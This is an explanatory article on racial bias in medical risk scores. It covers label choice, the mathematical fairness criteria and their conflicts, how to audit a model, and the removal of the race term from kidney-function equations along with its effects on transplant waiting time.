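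To test this, researchers used X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a federally funded study of people who had the disease or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network (a model that learns patterns directly from images) to predict from the X-ray alone how much pain the patient reported in each knee. They used 2,877 patients for training and 1,295 others for testing.

| Severity measure held constant | Gap in pain score between Black and other patients | Share of the gap explained |
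|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | – |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

Even among patients of the same race, the network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades did. This suggests that it detected real differences between knees, rather than just identifying a patient's race from the image and predicting more pain for Black patients. More than half of the gap remained, so factors outside the knee or damage that X-rays don't show may also matter.

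The racial makeup of the training data mattered as well as the label. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did. With training sets of the same size that included Black patients, it explained 4.9 times as much on average.

Severity on an X-ray influences who gets a knee replacement. The researchers estimated that using the network's measure instead of the radiologist's grade would double the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery, from 11% to 22%. They called this analysis speculative because they did not observe surgeons' decisions. They also could not tell which features of the knee the network used, or whether the extra operations would relieve pain. A patient's report of pain reflects the purpose of treatment more closely than a radiologist's grade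 does, but it doesn't show whether surgery would help.

### What changed after 2019

There is more public evidence of interest in the problem than of changes to products. Undark reported that two New York State departments had announced investigations into UnitedHealth Group. Health systems, insurers, software developers and regulators had also approached Obermeyer's team, which offered to audit their algorithms for free and recommend fixes. This evidence does not show how many companies accepted or what they changed.

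It is also unclear whether Optum's customers ever received a version with the new label. In an April 2023 Commonwealth Fund podcast, *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias*, Obermeyer said that many of the algorithms then used to direct extra help "have this huge bias". He returned to the subject in KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a June 2026 podcast episode about the industry's progress since the study.

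It is therefore uncertain whether cost is still the usual label in 2026. The trial that Duru and colleagues published in 2025 reflects older practice, because the insurer chose its patients between January 2018 and October 2019, almost entirely before the Science paper appeared. Obermeyer's 2023 remark is more recent, but it is one expert's impression, not a count of products. A hospital can ask its own vendor which outcome a model predicts, but researchers can't easily survey the whole market.

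## Measuring racial bias, and why the measures conflict

Even a model with a well-chosen label can work better for one racial group than another. Most ways to check for this are versions of three criteria, which computer scientists call independence, separation and sufficiency. When a disease is more common in one group than another, no realistic model can satisfy all three.

### Three criteria for a fair score

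In the formulas below, R is the risk score, Y is the true outcome (such as whether the patient is sick), B and W stand for Black and White patients, and P is a probability.

Independence means that scores don't vary with race:

P(R | B) = P(R | W)

A model that satisfies independence flags the same share of Black and White patients. This keeps a program from mostly passing over one group, and an auditor can check it without knowing who is sick. But independence doesn't account for differences in how common an illness is. If 40% of one group and 20% of the other have diabetes, a model that flags 20% of each group must miss at least half of the diabetes cases in the first group. University of Toronto instructors also object in their lecture slides that a hospital could satisfy independence by choosing patients carefully in one group and at random in the other.

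In the 2019 study, Black patients made up 12% of the sample but 17.7% of the patients whom the care-management software automatically identified, so an auditor who compared only these shares might have wrongly concluded that the software favored them.

Separation means that scores don't vary with race among people who have the same outcome:

P(R | Y, B) = P(R | Y, W)

For a yes-or-no flag, this criterion requires equal sensitivity and equal false positive rates across groups. The model is then no more likely to miss sick patients in one group than in another, and healthy patients in one group are no more likely to face unnecessary tests. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, point out that nobody can check the criterion until the outcomes are known. It is therefore useful for audits but doesn't help a doctor interpret an individual patient's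 score.

Sufficiency means that the same score goes with the same outcomes in each group:

P(Y | R, B) = P(Y | R, W)

Calibration by race protects patients from a score that understates how sick they are compared with others who have the same score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan observed in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that if a score is not calibrated this way, a decision-maker has a reason to treat people with equal scores differently according to race.

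### How calibration relates to sufficiency

Calibration by race, the main test in the Science study, compares only the average outcomes of patients with the same score. If the outcome is yes or no, this is equivalent to testing sufficiency, because the average is the share of patients who are sick. If the outcome is a count of chronic conditions, sufficiency requires the whole distribution of counts to match, not only the average. Two groups with the same score could both average four conditions while one has many more people with eight.

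Computer scientists often use a stricter definition, under which 30% of the patients who score 30% must be sick in every group. Benger and Ligett (2026) explain in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that any score meeting this definition also satisfies sufficiency, and that a score satisfying sufficiency can meet the stricter definition if the developer changes only the numbers it reports. For example, if half of the patients who score 30% are sick in both groups, the developer can report 50% instead.

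Developers often get close to sufficiency without trying. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that training a model purely for accuracy favors calibration by group and sufficiency over separation and independence. But this applies only to the outcome the model learned to predict, which for the 2019 software was cost.

A flag based on a calibrated score can also mean different things in different groups. Suppose a hospital flags everyone whose risk is at least 50%, and this is 200 people in each of two groups.

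| Score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 patients | 50 patients |
| 60% | 100 patients | 150 patients |
| Flagged patients who are sick | 150 of 200 (75%) | 135 of 200 (67.5%) |

Every score is accurate in both groups, but a flag is more reliable in group A because more of its flagged patients score far above the threshold. The share of flagged patients who are sick is called the positive predictive value (PPV). Chouldechova (2017) warned in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that calibrated scores can produce unequal PPVs in this way.

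Benger and Ligett worked out the most accurate yes-or-no rule that avoids the problem. It uses the patient's race as well as the score, and it may decide some cases at random. A hospital would have to explain to some patients why others with the same score got a different decision.

### A worked example of the conflict

Take a group of N patients with a base rate of p, so that pN of them are sick. The model correctly flags a share of the sick equal to its sensitivity, which gives sensitivity × pN correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. For example, if 60% of flagged patients are sick, there are 40 false flags for every 60 correct ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the number of healthy patients, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

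FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × sensitivity

Chouldechova used this identity to show that a model with the same PPV in two groups can't also have equal error rates if the base rates differ. The table applies the identity to two groups of 1,000 patients. In both, the model has a sensitivity of 75% and a PPV of 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients (base rate) | 200 (20%) | 400 (40%) |
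| Sick patients flagged | 150 | 300 |
| All patients flagged | 250 | 500 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 100 | 200 |
| All healthy patients | 800 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 33.3% |

Healthy people in group B are more than two and a half times as likely to get a false flag. Group B has twice as many sick patients, so it also has twice as many false flags, and it has fewer healthy people to receive them.

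Suppose the developer improved the model for group B until its false positive rate was also 12.5%, with its sensitivity unchanged. Group B would then have 75 false flags instead of 200, and its PPV would rise to 80%. The two groups would have equal error rates, but a flag would mean an 80% chance of illness in group B and a 60% chance in group A.

The model in the table doesn't fully satisfy sufficiency either, because unflagged patients are more likely to be sick in group B (100 of 500, or 20%) than in group A (50 of 750, or 6.7%). Suppose a different model did satisfy it, with 60% of flagged patients and 10% of unflagged patients sick in each group. It would have to flag 200 people in group A and 600 in group B. Its sensitivity would be 60% in group A and 90% in group B, and its false positive rates would be 10% and 40%.

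The conflict became widely known through a dispute about COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2016 that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at about the same rate. Chouldechova found that both claims were correct. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended within two years. With equal PPVs and equal sensitivity, those base rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The rest of the gap came from higher sensitivity for Black defendants.

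This doesn't settle whether COMPAS was fair, because Kleinberg and colleagues define reoffending as a future arrest, and arrests depend on policing as well as on crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same behavior, the recorded base rates are biased.

### When the conflict disappears

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, without choosing any threshold. Let x be the average score of healthy patients and y the average score of sick patients. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate. If the model also satisfies separation, x and y are the same in both groups. For base rates of 20% and 40%, this gives

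0.8x + 0.2y = 0.2

0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so every healthy patient scores 0% and every sick patient scores 100%. Calibration and separation are therefore compatible if the model predicts perfectly. They are also compatible if the base rates are equal, because the two equations are then the same and have many solutions, although equal base rates don't make a model fair.

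Independence has less room. A calibrated model's average scores must differ whenever the base rates do, even if its predictions are perfect.

Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. A hospital can't attribute a large gap in error rates to a small difference in base rates. If group B's base rate in the worked example were 22% instead of 40%, its false positive rate would be 14.1%, compared with 12.5% in group A.

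Yes-or-no flags allow another exception. If a model never flags a healthy person, every group has a PPV of 100% and a false positive rate of zero, and sensitivity can also be equal across groups. The risk among unflagged patients would still differ between groups, so the model wouldn't fully satisfy sufficiency.

*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) argues that calibration and equal error rates are compatible. These results are sometimes summarized as showing the opposite, which is too broad. The improved model in the worked example can satisfy both criteria. Suppose it gives flagged patients a score of 60% in group A and 80% in group B, and gives the others 6.7% and 16%. All four scores are accurate, and a threshold of 50% produces a sensitivity of 75% and a false positive rate of 12.5% in both groups. The scores still violate separation, because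 sick patients' scores average 47% in group A and 64% in group B.

The conflict between fairness measures also doesn't justify label bias. The theorems apply to several measures of the same outcome, whereas the 2019 software looked fair when judged by cost and unfair when judged by illness, which are different outcomes. Changing its label made its scores fairer, which the theorems don't rule out.

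When there is a real trade-off, the right measure depends on what happens after a patient is flagged. In a care program, a false flag may waste a nurse's phone call, but a missed patient gets no help, so sensitivity matters most. If a flag leads to an invasive biopsy, healthy people in the group with the higher false positive rate undergo needless biopsies more often. A doctor who weighs a score along with other evidence needs it to mean the same thing in every group, a criterion called sufficiency. Developers can also train a model to meet one of these criteria, though this sometimes makes it less accurate.

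Medical societies have rarely discussed the choice in these terms. Adibi and Sadatsafavi searched seven of their policy documents on race in clinical formulas and found no fairness terminology and no citations of the main fairness papers. Fairness researchers rarely cite leading medical journals either. In three years of papers from the leading conference on algorithmic fairness, those journals received 519 of 39,203 citations (1.3%). Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that clinical researchers were nonetheless testing lung formulas for something like sufficiency before computer scientists formalized it.

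### How to audit a model

An audit of a risk score for racial bias has five main steps:

1. Name the intended target. The auditor writes down what the hospital wants to know, such as who needs more care, before looking at what the model predicts.
2. Choose an outcome that doesn't depend on the label. For a model trained on cost, this could be blood pressure or a laboratory result.
3. Compare groups at equal scores. The auditor sorts patients into narrow bands by score and compares the outcomes of each racial group within each band.
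4. Check error rates at the threshold in use. Sensitivity and false positive rates change with the threshold, so results at another threshold may not apply to the hospital's patients.
5. Report uncertainty. Every gap between groups needs a confidence interval and the number of patients behind it.

Language models that answer in prose may have no score or threshold, so researchers often change only the patient's stated race and compare the answers.

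Recent frameworks turn parts of this procedure into software. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) rates a model as pass, fail or inconclusive on several tests, based on 95% confidence intervals. It calculates the intervals by bootstrapping, or redrawing the patient sample many times and measuring how much the result varies. It also corrects for the number of tests, since an auditor who compares many groups on many measures will find some gaps by chance.

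One test compares a model's AUC across demographic groups. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 99,492 hospital records of people with diabetes, the AUC differed by 0.262 between groups, a very large gap. Shifting the threshold also changed the decision for up to 49.1% of patients, so an audit should use the hospital's real threshold. On a national health survey of 4,096 people, the audit framework's results were "inconclusive", a more informative label than "no significant difference", which readers can easily mistake for evidence that a model is fair.

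Bellibatlu and colleagues write that standard parity checks could not have flagged the software in the 2019 study, and they recommend comparing scores with an independent measure of need. This is good advice, but their framework treats the comparison as a diagnostic, and a bad result doesn't fail the model. A model with the same fault could therefore pass all the formal tests, and the hospital would learn of the problem only by reading the diagnostic.

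### How audits mislead

The outcome records may be biased even if they are separate from the label. Imagine 100 sick patients in each of two groups. Doctors have diagnosed 90 in group A and 70 in group B, and the model flags 80% of the diagnosed patients and 20% of the undiagnosed ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed patients flagged | 72 of 90 | 56 of 70 |
| Undiagnosed patients flagged | 2 of 10 | 6 of 30 |
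| Sensitivity in the audit | 80% | 80% |
| True sensitivity | 74% | 62% |

An audit based on diagnoses would find no gap between the groups, although the model misses 38 sick people in group B and 26 in group A. The audit would also count eight correctly flagged patients as false positives because they had not been diagnosed. Testing a random sample of patients for the disease would reveal the gap.

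Mistakes in the race data can make a gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a model finds 80% of sick White patients and 60% of sick Black patients, with 1,000 sick patients in each group, and the hospital has recorded 29% of the Black patients as White, which is about the error rate Klinger and colleagues found. The apparent sensitivity for White patients falls to 75.5%, and the measured gap shrinks from 20 points to 15.5. Dropping patients whose race is missing can also distort the result. If they are mostly people who seldom see a doctor, the audit leaves out those whose illnesses are most likely to be missing from the records.

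The racial categories themselves may also be unreliable. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that the data behind widely used lung-function formulas mix patients' own reports of race with categories assigned by researchers, who gave everyone at certain study sites the same category. Differences between these groups may therefore partly reflect differences between study sites.

Trials of AI devices often leave out people who don't speak English, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. An audit of the data from such a trial can't detect a problem that mainly affects them.

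Small groups can hide very bad results. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give a formula for how badly a model could be doing in a group whose results nobody has reported:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / x

Here x is the group's share of the test patients. If overall sensitivity is 84% and women make up 47% of patients, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. Asian patients made up a median of about 14% of the data sets that reported race. An algorithm could miss every sick patient in a group that size and still have an overall sensitivity of 86%. The formula gives a worst case, not an estimate. It is exact only if the disease is equally common in all groups, because sensitivity is measured only among sick patients.

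Measuring a group's results directly requires many patients. Walston and colleagues calculated that estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points requires about 139 sick patients per group. If 10% of patients have the disease, each group needs about 1,400 patients in total. To include that many from a racial group that makes up 12% of a hospital's patients, a random sample would need about 11,700 people. By this standard, 14 of the 21 tuberculosis data sets they examined may be too small even to compare men with women.

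A model that treats similar patients alike can still perform differently across racial groups if the groups differ in case mix, the types and severity of illness among their patients. Suppose a model detects 90% of advanced cancers and 60% of early ones, whatever the patient's race. If 70% of the cancers in group A and 40% of those in group B are advanced, the model's sensitivity will be 81% in group A and 72% in group B.

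Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026), in *Fairboard*, found large effects of this kind in 18 models that outline brain tumors on scans. They ran every model on scans from 648 patients in two data sets. Differences between patients explained 31% to 72% of the variation in performance, depending on the measure, while differences between models explained only 4% to 22%. The models did worse on patients who had undergone only a biopsy than on those whose surgeons had removed the whole tumor. Ruffle and colleagues' audit tool therefore includes regressions, which estimate the effect of each patient characteristic while holding the others constant. The paper did not report results by race.

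Adjusting for case mix can also hide a real harm. If Black patients are diagnosed later because of worse access to care, a model that fails on advanced disease will fail them more often. Holding the stage of disease constant would remove that gap from the audit, but the model would still miss their diagnoses. Auditors should report both the adjusted figure, which helps explain the gap, and the unadjusted figure, which shows how many patients it affects.

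### How often papers report results by race

Most published studies of medical AI don't include enough information to measure racial bias. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies that tested commercial AI products for radiology. Only 45 (8%) gave the racial or ethnic makeup of their patients, and 12 of those acknowledged that their patients came mainly from one group. Just 8 studies gave both the number of patients and the model's performance for each racial group.

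Newer studies were not significantly more likely than older ones to report results by race or for any demographic group. Funding from the product's manufacturer made no clear difference either. The review covers studies found in a November 2024 search, so it doesn't cover any improvement in practice since.

Reviews of other kinds of medical AI have found similar gaps:

- Ong, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies*, examined 268 studies of eye care from 2020 to 2023. They found that 96 (36%) reported patients' race, ethnicity or ancestry.
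- *Artificial-intelligence–based developmental screening for pre-school children (ages 3–6)* found one tool, SenseToKnow, whose developers explicitly reported stable accuracy across sex, race and ethnicity.
- *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* looked at the public documents for products approved in Japan. None gave performance by age, sex or ethnicity.

Failure to report race isn't evidence that a product is biased. Researchers in some countries don't routinely record race, but that can't fully explain the missing data, because only 21 of the 74 studies with U.S. data in Ong and colleagues' review reported it.

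Radiologists have proposed that imaging data sets routinely include age, sex, race and ethnicity, as far as patient privacy allows, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists offer roadmap for measuring and addressing AI bias*. Their paper also covers how researchers define demographic groups, which many studies leave unexplained. Of the 41 eye studies in Ong and colleagues' review that were funded by the National Institutes of Health and reported race, only 7 explained how they had determined it. Readers of the other 34 can't tell whether patients chose their own category or someone else assigned it.

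## The race term in kidney function estimates

Researchers can audit a kidney formula more directly than most medical algorithms because they can measure kidney function in a laboratory and compare it with the estimate. From 1999 until 2021, the standard U.S. formulas raised the estimate for Black patients by 16% to 21%, which made their kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result.

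### Why doctors use creatinine

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. The figures below omit its unit, milliliters per minute per 1.73 square meters of body surface. To measure GFR, a laboratory gives the patient a substance such as iohexol and tracks how fast the kidneys clear it. This measurement is slow, expensive and invasive, so doctors usually rely on an estimate, the eGFR.

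The estimate starts from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A high level suggests that the kidneys are filtering poorly, and the test is quick and cheap. But Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) explain in *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* that creatinine also depends on other factors. People with more muscle make more of it, a high-protein diet can raise it, and the antibiotic trimethoprim raises it without changing the GFR. Formulas therefore add age and sex, which partly account for differences in muscle.

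The first widely used formula with a race term came from the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study in 1999. Its developers had measured GFR in 1,628 patients and found that Black patients had higher creatinine than White patients with the same GFR, age and sex, so they multiplied the formula's estimate for Black patients by 1.21. In 2009, the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) replaced it with a formula based on data from 8,254 people, which used a multiplier of 1.159.

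### The equations and one patient

Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, give the coefficients of the 2009 equation and of the version that replaced it. The 2009 equation is

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^a × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × F × B

Scr is creatinine in milligrams per deciliter, and κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. F is 1.018 for women and 1 for men, and B is 1.159 for Black patients and 1 for everyone else. The exponent a is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. The "min" and "max" terms let the curve have one slope for low creatinine and another for high creatinine. When creatinine is above κ, the "min" term equals 1 and drops out. (The published age factor is 0.9929, which most sources round to 0.993.)

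The 2021 equation has the same form without race:

eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^a × max(Scr/κ, 1)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age × F

Here a is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men, and F is 1.012 for women and 1 for men. Inker and colleagues removed the race term by refitting the equation to data from the same 8,254 people without race as an input, so the other coefficients changed too.

For a 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5, both equations start by dividing the creatinine by 0.9, which gives 3.89. The 2009 equation then becomes 141 × 0.1936 × 0.6795, or 18.5. If he is Black, that result is multiplied by 1.159, which gives 21.5. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.1960 × 0.7103, or 19.8, whatever his race.

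These differences matter because a patient can start to accrue waiting time for a transplant once their GFR falls to 20, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*. Patients also accrue time once they start dialysis, but those who qualify only then have lost the chance to build up time before it. The last column below shows how high this man's creatinine must rise before his estimate reaches 20.

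| Equation | eGFR at a creatinine of 3.5 | Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, not Black | 18.5 | 3.29 |
| 2009, Black | 21.5 | 3.72 |
| 2021, any race | 19.8 | 3.47 |

Under the 2009 equation, a Black patient whose eGFR would have been 20 without the race term got 23.2. If his eGFR then fell by 3 points a year, he would have started accruing waiting time for a transplant about 13 months later. Under the 2021 equation, Black patients start accruing time earlier than before, and everyone else starts later. A White man of 55 with a creatinine of 3.4 had an eGFR of 19.2 under the old equation, which was low enough to qualify, but he has 20.5 under the new one, which is too high.

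### The case for the term

The main argument for the race term was that it made the estimates more accurate. In the data behind the 2009 equation, Black participants' measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher than that of other participants with the same creatinine, age and sex. An equation that did not account for this difference would underestimate Black patients' kidney function.

The people who introduced the term also saw it as a step toward fairer medicine. An earlier formula, from 1976, was based on data from 249 Canadian men, and its developers didn't describe the men's race. In The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025), David Jones, a historian of medicine at Harvard, said that race-adjusted tools were often a well-intentioned effort to do right by Black patients, but that people didn't look carefully enough at how the tools worked in practice.

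Nobody has firmly established why creatinine differed. The developers of the MDRD formula cited studies reporting that Black people have more muscle on average, but Mohottige and colleagues object that those studies chose their participants poorly and lacked validated ways to measure muscle. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) looked for other explanations in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, reports that leaving race out made their creatinine-based estimates less accurate even after they accounted for several other influences on creatinine. This weakens the muscle explanation, at least as far as they could measure it, and makes the difference harder to dismiss as a mistake.

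### The case against it

An average difference in a study sample doesn't justify the same multiplier for every Black patient. The racial categories used to derive the multiplier were also crude. Mohottige and colleagues report that staff in the MDRD study assigned patients' ethnicity by skin color, and that the analysis counted 87 Hispanic patients, 17 Asian patients and 23 "others" as White. Many of the Black participants whose data were used to develop the 2009 equation came from a single study of people with high blood pressure, which excluded anyone with diabetes. Almost half of that group had an annual income below $15,000.

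The multiplier did not work outside the United States, although it should have if it captured something biological about African ancestry. The equations performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and using the multiplier substantially overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry in Europe. Race was at best a loose proxy for whatever raised creatinine in the American samples.

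The other major objection concerns the effect on patients. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as White Americans to develop kidney failure, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026). A higher eGFR can delay both referral to a specialist and placement on the transplant list.

That delay was an error only if the estimate was too high. If a Black patient with an eGFR of 21.5 really had a GFR of 21.5, the rule treated him the same as a White patient with the same kidney function. If his real GFR was 18.5, he lost waiting time he should have had. The data do not clearly support the second case, though news reports usually assume it.

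### What the 2021 equation gained and lost

Inker and colleagues tested the equations on 4,050 people, 579 of them Black, whose data were not used to develop the 2009 version. In the table, a positive error means the estimate was higher than the measured GFR, so the kidneys looked healthier than they were. Errors are medians, and the last two columns give the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value.

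| Equation | Error, Black | Error, non-Black | Within 30%, Black | Within 30%, non-Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race term | +3.7 | +0.5 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009, race term deleted | −7.1 | +0.5 | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021 | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |

The old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function in this sample. Deleting the race term, as some hospitals had already done, produced a larger underestimate. The 2021 equation typically underestimates Black patients' kidney function by about as much as the old one overestimated it. For everyone else, the old equation was nearly unbiased, while the new one typically gives estimates about 4 points too high.

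The gap between the two groups' errors therefore grew from 3.2 points to 7.6. By this measure, the race-free equation is more racially biased than the one it replaced. Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black participants in the data used to fit the equation from 0% to 100%. This moved the errors in both groups up or down but left the gap unchanged, because an equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex cannot close it.

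Two details make the old equation's error harder to interpret. The studies had measured GFR by different methods, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the 2009 equation's estimates were accurate for Black patients and too low for everyone else. The gap of about 3 points between the groups remained, but it was no longer clear which group's estimates were wrong. Also, only 14 of the 579 Black participants had a measured GFR below 30, far too few to show how well any of these equations works near 20, where the transplant rule applies.

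A joint task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology nonetheless recommended that every U.S. laboratory adopt the 2021 equation immediately. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients*, a review for pharmacists, describes how the task force spent ten months comparing the options on six criteria, including accuracy, the consequences for care, and how easily laboratories could make the change. Four of the researchers behind the new equation, including Inker, were on the task force.

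The choice is defensible if a moderate error shared across groups is better than asking for a patient's race, which has implications beyond kidney care. But it made the estimates less accurate, mostly for non-Black patients.

### Diagnoses, drugs and donors

Inker and colleagues used a national health survey to estimate how the new equation would change diagnoses. The number of Black adults classified as having chronic kidney disease would rise from 4.56 million to 5.18 million, while the number among other adults would fall from 25.17 million to 22.02 million. Some of the new diagnoses would lead to earlier treatment, and others would be wrong. Some people who lost the diagnosis would miss care they needed.

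Doctors also use eGFR to choose drugs and doses. Patients with an eGFR below 30 generally should not take metformin, a common diabetes drug. A Black man of 55 with a creatinine of 2.5 had an eGFR of 32.3 under the 2009 equation and has 29.6 under the new one, so he would have to stop taking it. A White man of the same age with a creatinine of 2.4 goes from 29.3 to 31.1, so he would no longer have to stop. If the old estimates were more accurate, the first man loses a useful drug and the second stays on one that his kidneys may not handle safely.

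Potential kidney donors face the same problem at higher levels of kidney function. The estimated GFR of a 40-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 1.2 drops from 87 to 78. A transplant program that required at least 80 would now turn him away if it relied on the estimate, and his relative might not get a transplant. Programs can avoid this mistake by measuring GFR directly. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate in observational and interventional studies* notes that an estimate can't replace that measurement before a donation.

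### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for U.S. transplants, banned race-based estimates on July 27, 2022. The ban helped new patients but did nothing for Black patients already on the list, whose waiting time had started late. In December 2022 the network's board voted unanimously to backdate the start of their waiting time.

The order took effect on January 5, 2023, and gave hospitals until January 3, 2024, to review their lists, according to *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*, from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS), the nonprofit that has run the network for the government. For each Black candidate, the hospital looks for old laboratory results showing that the patient would have qualified sooner without the race term. It then asks the network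 to move the start of the patient's waiting time to an earlier date. If the man in the example had a creatinine of 3.5 in March 2018 but his waiting time began only when he started dialysis in January 2020, he would gain 22 months.

The remedy itself depends on recorded race. In *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, a briefing for the network's board, Poff (2025) explains that only candidates registered as Black or African American are eligible, so a clerk's mistake can deprive someone of years of credit. The briefing proposed requiring hospitals to keep written procedures for confirming race and searching for old records, and to tell every candidate whether they had found any. Hospitals must still check each new patient they register.

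The lack of usable old laboratory records is often the main obstacle to receiving extra waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 Black patients whom one transplant center considered eligible. Only 109 received extra time, a median of 1.7 years, and 104 had no usable laboratory records. Another 26 had already received a transplant, 26 were no longer on the list and 9 had died.

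Some patients want more than a corrected date, and in February 2026 a federal judge was considering whether to allow a class action against UNOS and the Cedars-Sinai hospital over the old formula, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

### Did the order lead to more transplants?

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the first national study of the order's effects in JAMA Internal Medicine on March 9, 2026. They used an interrupted time series, estimating the trend before the policy started and then checking for a jump or a change in slope afterward. Their data covered transplants from January 2022 to June 2025 among 181,314 adults on the active list, of whom 56,344 were Black.

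HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) reported that hospitals obtained 51,061 years of credit for 21,119 candidates. The median gain was 1.7 years, and a quarter of these patients gained 3 years or more. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). It then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month, but the rate for other candidates did too, so the decline is probably not a sign that the policy's effect wore off.

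Transplants from deceased donors, which depend on a patient's place on the waiting list, rose for Black candidates, while transplants from living donors, who usually choose the recipient, did not change significantly. This is consistent with waiting time having caused the increase.

By June 2025, 7,484 of the patients with credit had received a kidney, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Many of them would have received one anyway, so the policy did not cause all of these transplants.

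It is less certain that nobody lost out. A doctor who wrote a commentary on the study took the results as evidence that other races were not harmed, and the rate for non-Black candidates did not change significantly. But waiting time only determines a patient's place in line, so if the supply of kidneys is fixed, an earlier transplant for one person means a later one for someone else. Khazanchi cautioned that more kidneys had become available in those years (Oza, 2026, *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*).

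A rough calculation suggests that the study can't rule out a loss of kidneys among non-Black candidates equal to the gain among Black candidates. There were 2.2 non-Black candidates for every Black one, so if the supply hadn't grown, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have required a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for the others. That is just outside the reported interval for non-Black candidates, which runs from a loss of 1.8 to a gain of 0.7. But if the true gain for Black candidates was 3.5, the low end of its interval, the matching loss would be only 1.6, which is inside the interval for the others. (HCPLive gives the estimate for non-Black candidates as a gain of 0.6, but the middle of the interval is a loss of about 0.6, so a minus sign was probably dropped.) The growing supply may have kept other patients' transplant rate from falling while still leaving them with fewer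 kidneys than they would otherwise have received.

The study also had no randomized comparison group. Its "before" period includes the July 2022 ban, so the baseline may already reflect some effects of the switch to race-free estimates.

Most Black candidates got no credit. The Inquirer reported that less than a third did, and Oza put the share at 27%. Both figures must use a larger denominator than the study's sample, in which 21,119 of 56,344 candidates (37%) got credit. Some candidates without credit never had a qualifying test because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys failed. Others may have been treated at hospitals with less time to search for old records. Khazanchi pointed out that the policy favors people who had regular care, so it could widen the gap between them and patients who became very sick quickly. It also can't help people who never reached the waiting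 list.

### Cystatin C

Cystatin C is a protein in the blood that the kidneys also filter out. Its level depends less on muscle and diet than creatinine's does, and the standard 2012 equation for it has never included race. Inker and colleagues tested cystatin C on the same 4,050 people, alone and in a new race-free equation that combines it with creatinine.

| Equation | Error, Black | Error, non-Black | Within 30%, Black | Within 30%, non-Black |
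|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, creatinine only | −3.6 | +3.9 | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2012, cystatin C only | +0.1 | −0.7 | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 2021, both | −0.1 | +2.9 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Cystatin C alone nearly eliminates the racial gap in typical error, but individual estimates still vary about as much as they do with creatinine. Combining the two gives the most accurate individual estimates in each group. The combination still overestimates kidney function in non-Black patients by about 3 points, which leaves a smaller racial gap than creatinine alone.

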